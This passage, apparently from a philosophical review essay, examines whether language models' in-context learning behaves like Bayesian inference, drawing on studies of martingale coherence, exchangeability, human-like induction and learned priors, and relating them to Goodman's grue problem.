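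For intermediate numbers of urns, a transformer first behaved like the generalising predictor and then, with more training, like the memorising one. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this by treating pretraining as a Bayesian choice between the two. The memorising predictor fits the pretraining data better, and this advantage grows with training. But it is also more complex, because it must store every urn, and they assume that networks favour simple solutions. The better fit therefore takes much longer to outweigh the complexity when there are many urns. They correctly predicted that the time needed would grow faster than linearly with the number of tasks.

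Their formula, which has three adjustable numbers, matched the transformers' next-token predictions almost exactly, including in conditions that they had not used to set those numbers. The formula is therefore more than a prior worked out from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. It also splits the inductive commitment into two priors. The first covers the tasks that might lie behind a prompt, and comes from pretraining. The second covers the predictors the network might become, and favours simpler ones from the outset. The formula assumes this preference for simplicity and doesn't show whether it comes from the architecture or the optimiser.

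### Checking a model's predictions for coherence

Nobody can write down the pretraining tasks of a commercial language model, so researchers have looked for properties that any suitable Bayesian would have. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, consider data whose order does not matter, such as coin tosses or the results of patients in a drug trial. A Bayesian who knows this has an exchangeable prior, one that ignores order. Her predictions therefore have the martingale property, which means that if she generates further observations from her own predictions and updates on them, her prediction stays the same on average.

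The colour prior has this property. After one green emerald, it gives each later emerald a 2/3 probability of being green. Suppose the learner imagines the second emerald before predicting the third. With probability 2/3 she imagines green, and her probability that the third is green rises to 3/4. With probability 1/3 she imagines blue, and it falls to 1/2. The average is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, the same as before she imagined anything. If a model's average changes, Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination", because the model has treated outcomes it generated itself as evidence.

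The tests covered models of the time, including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one experiment, a model read 50 random outcomes and then generated either 25 or 100 more. Over 25 outcomes, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100, the models fell outside that range more often. When the numbers were drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and further tests found problems with GPT-3.5 too. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were symptoms and diagnoses written out in words.

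We should expect any approximation to fail sometimes over long runs. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. Falck and colleagues allowed for this by keeping the runs fairly short and removing outliers, but still concluded that they had falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

This conclusion is too broad. Consider a learner who gives the first emerald a probability of 0.5 of being green, and the second 0.9 if the first was green and 0.5 if it was blue. Before she sees either, her probability that the second is green is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, which differs from the 0.5 she gives the first, so she fails the test. Yet she has a valid prior, with 0.45 for GG, 0.05 for GB and 0.25 each for BG and BB, and she conditionalises on it correctly. As we saw with the urns, any predictor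 that gives a probability after every history has a matching prior over sequences. Falck and colleagues showed that the models' priors were not exchangeable, which is a fault when the data are patients in a trial. But these models learned from text, where order nearly always matters, so it would be strange if they ignored it in every list.

Redesigning the network to ignore the order of its examples would not be enough to fix this, according to *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025). The learner in the last example has seen only one emerald when she predicts the second, so she has no order to ignore, but she still gives GB and BG different probabilities.

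### How close to Bayesian

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exactly exchangeable, meaning that the probability they give a sequence can depend on its order, and measure in bits how much this worsens their predictions. A prediction's loss is one bit if it gave the actual outcome a probability of 1/2, two bits for 1/4, and so on. If the data really come from the Bayesian predictor's own distribution, the model's expected loss exceeds the Bayesian's by the sum, over all predictions, of a standard measure of the distance between their probabilities. Order affects the expected loss only to the extent that it adds to that distance.

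Two versions of the Qwen2.5 model were given 256 random zeros and ones, and their predictions of the next digit were compared with a Bayesian's. To avoid huge penalties for overconfidence, 1% of a uniform guess was mixed into each prediction before scoring. The smaller version's average loss was 0.020 bits per prediction higher than the Bayesian's, and the larger version's was 0.011 bits higher. The smaller version's probabilities were off by about four percentage points on average. That is close, but someone who has seen 256 tosses of a fair coin is uncertain of its bias by only about three points.

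Reporting the observed frequency would also do well after so many outcomes, so a comparison with few examples is more telling. Someone who only reports frequencies gives white a probability of zero after three red balls, while the Qwen models kept some probability for symbols they had not yet seen, as a Bayesian would. Chlon and colleagues also treat the rule of adding one to each count as a non-Bayesian alternative. But this rule is the Bayesian formula for the urn with a random p, so comparing the models with it can only help distinguish one prior from another.

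Work from 2026 has mostly continued in this direction. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* describes experiments in which Agarwal, Dalal and Misra trained small transformers on tasks where the exact posterior could be calculated, and the transformers came close to it. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) connects the question with the approach to statistics that starts from predictions instead of a prior over parameters. If a model's predictions have the martingale property, they define a distribution over a hidden parameter, even though nobody trained the model with one. The paper aims to stabilise language models so that their predictions have this property. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) begins with a more basic requirement. It asks models for probabilities of future political and economic events and checks whether a bookmaker could combine bets at those probabilities into a sure loss,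 as with Ada. It argues that comparing a model's answers with a Bayesian posterior makes little sense without this minimum of coherence.

The language models that researchers have tested do not exactly match a Bayesian learner that treats the examples as exchangeable, but some come close in simple tasks. This is a claim about how a trained model responds to a prompt. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* notes that it doesn't imply that gradient descent was conditionalising on the pretraining text when it set the weights.

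### Commitments shared with people

A model trained on human writing might generalise as people do. Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, tested this with a task that psychologists have used since the 1970s. Participants learn that robins have some unfamiliar property and judge how likely it is that sparrows, geese or all birds have it too. Because the property is unfamiliar, learners can't rely on how it has been used before and have to draw on what they already know about birds.

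The researchers compared people's judgements with those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven known patterns. For example, people are more willing to extend a property from robins to sparrows than from robins to geese, and they treat a property shared by hippos and hamsters as better evidence about mammals than one shared by hippos and rhinos. GPT-3.5 missed many of the patterns. GPT-4 reproduced nearly all of them, but it missed one notable effect. When people are told that flies have a property, they think bees may well have it too. If they are told that flies and orangutans both have it, they become less confident about bees, presumably because the property no longer seems special to insects.

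Han and colleagues studied models from 2023, and their results don't show how GPT-4 came to agree with people. One plausible explanation is that its pretraining text contains many human generalisations about birds and mammals. Goodman thought a predicate becomes fit for projection by being entrenched, that is, used often in past generalisations. Even if he was wrong, a language model could come to project the predicates that are entrenched in its pretraining text.

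Some agreement between models and people may depend on how the models were trained. English speakers turn "The dog can bark" into the question "Can the dog bark?" A learner who sees only sentences like this could conclude that speakers move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. For "The dog that is sleeping can bark", the first rule gives "Is the dog that sleeping can bark?" and the second gives the correct "Can the dog that is sleeping bark?"

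The ambiguous examples here are in the training data rather than a prompt, but the problem has the same structure as grue. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, report that in a 2018 study by McCoy and colleagues, networks trained to turn statements into questions learned the first rule. In 2025, Ahuja and colleagues used the same training data with a different, more realistic training objective, and this change led their models to learn the second rule.

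### Soft priors and their critics

Futrell and Mahowald argued in an article that language models can teach linguists something, and later replied to 25 commentaries on it. Many linguists have explained how children learn grammar by supposing that the mind allows only a few kinds, so a child only has to work out which one to use. Futrell and Mahowald think language models point to another possibility. They write that a large network's biases look more like "soft Bayesian priors" than a hard limit on hypotheses. These biases arise from several sources, and many are useful for tasks that have nothing to do with language.

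Two of the commentators, Rawski and Heinz, doubt that the contrast between hard and soft constraints makes sense, because any learner has a fixed class of computable hypotheses, which is a hard limit. They add that a bias belonging to a particular architecture is not general. Futrell and Mahowald answer that the observation about hard limits is trivial, because every learner has hard constraints in this sense. The experiments with random labels support this answer, since they showed that the hard limit on what a network can express explains very little about how it generalises.

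Another dispute concerns "impossible" languages, which follow rules that no human language has, such as putting a word at a fixed position counted from the start of the sentence. Critics argue that if a model learns these as easily as English, its biases can't resemble ours. Bowers and Mitchell took a 2024 study by Kallini and colleagues to show that only two such languages were harder to learn than English. Futrell and Mahowald, who co-wrote that study, say that all the impossible variants were harder. They also cite a 2003 experiment in which people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. If that is right, people would also fail a test that requires learners to be unable to learn such languages.

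Futrell and Mahowald use "soft prior" to describe how networks behave, and the description works well. In the studies they discuss, some languages are harder for models than others, as we would expect from a prior favouring certain grammars. But like Griffiths's broad use of "prior", the term leaves open what we would have to change to make a model learn differently.

### Where learned priors come from

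If pretraining supplies the prior, someone who controls the training tasks can choose it. Raventós and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which every pretraining sequence used a new task drawn from a Gaussian distribution. Transformers trained this way learned to do ridge regression with the best setting for that distribution, so they acquired the prior used to generate the tasks. McCoy and Griffiths did something similar for language, using a prior over symbolic hypotheses, in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*.

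But a network also needs an inductive commitment to learn a prior from tasks, just as Ebtekar and colleagues' learner did with its record of 100 conjunctions. The transformers in the regression experiments needed one too, because their list of tasks fitted both "only these tasks exist" and "tasks come from a Gaussian distribution". Weight decay and network size helped determine which of these hypotheses a transformer acted on.

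The grue problem also applies to tasks. The tasks seen in pretraining fit the hypothesis that tasks always come from a Gaussian distribution. They fit equally well the hypothesis that tasks come from that distribution until pretraining ends, and that every slope is 5 afterwards. Adding more pretraining tasks would not distinguish between these hypotheses, just as examining more emeralds before t does not distinguish green from grue.

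Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, argues that training a language model requires few assumptions. Developers must choose the number of layers, the number of nodes in each and other such settings, but these choices do not concern human language, and gradient descent derives the rest from the text. He is right that nobody has to write a grammar into the network. But an assumption that is not about language can still affect what a model learns about language, just as the choice between metres and decimetres affected a prediction without being about the object. Xie and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same documents, and one architecture learned much better from prompts than the other.

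For any network, the regress ends with the architecture, the starting weights and the optimiser, which the network did not learn from its data. Researchers chose these largely because they had worked well on earlier problems. The researchers were also generalising from past cases when they expected these choices to work on new problems.
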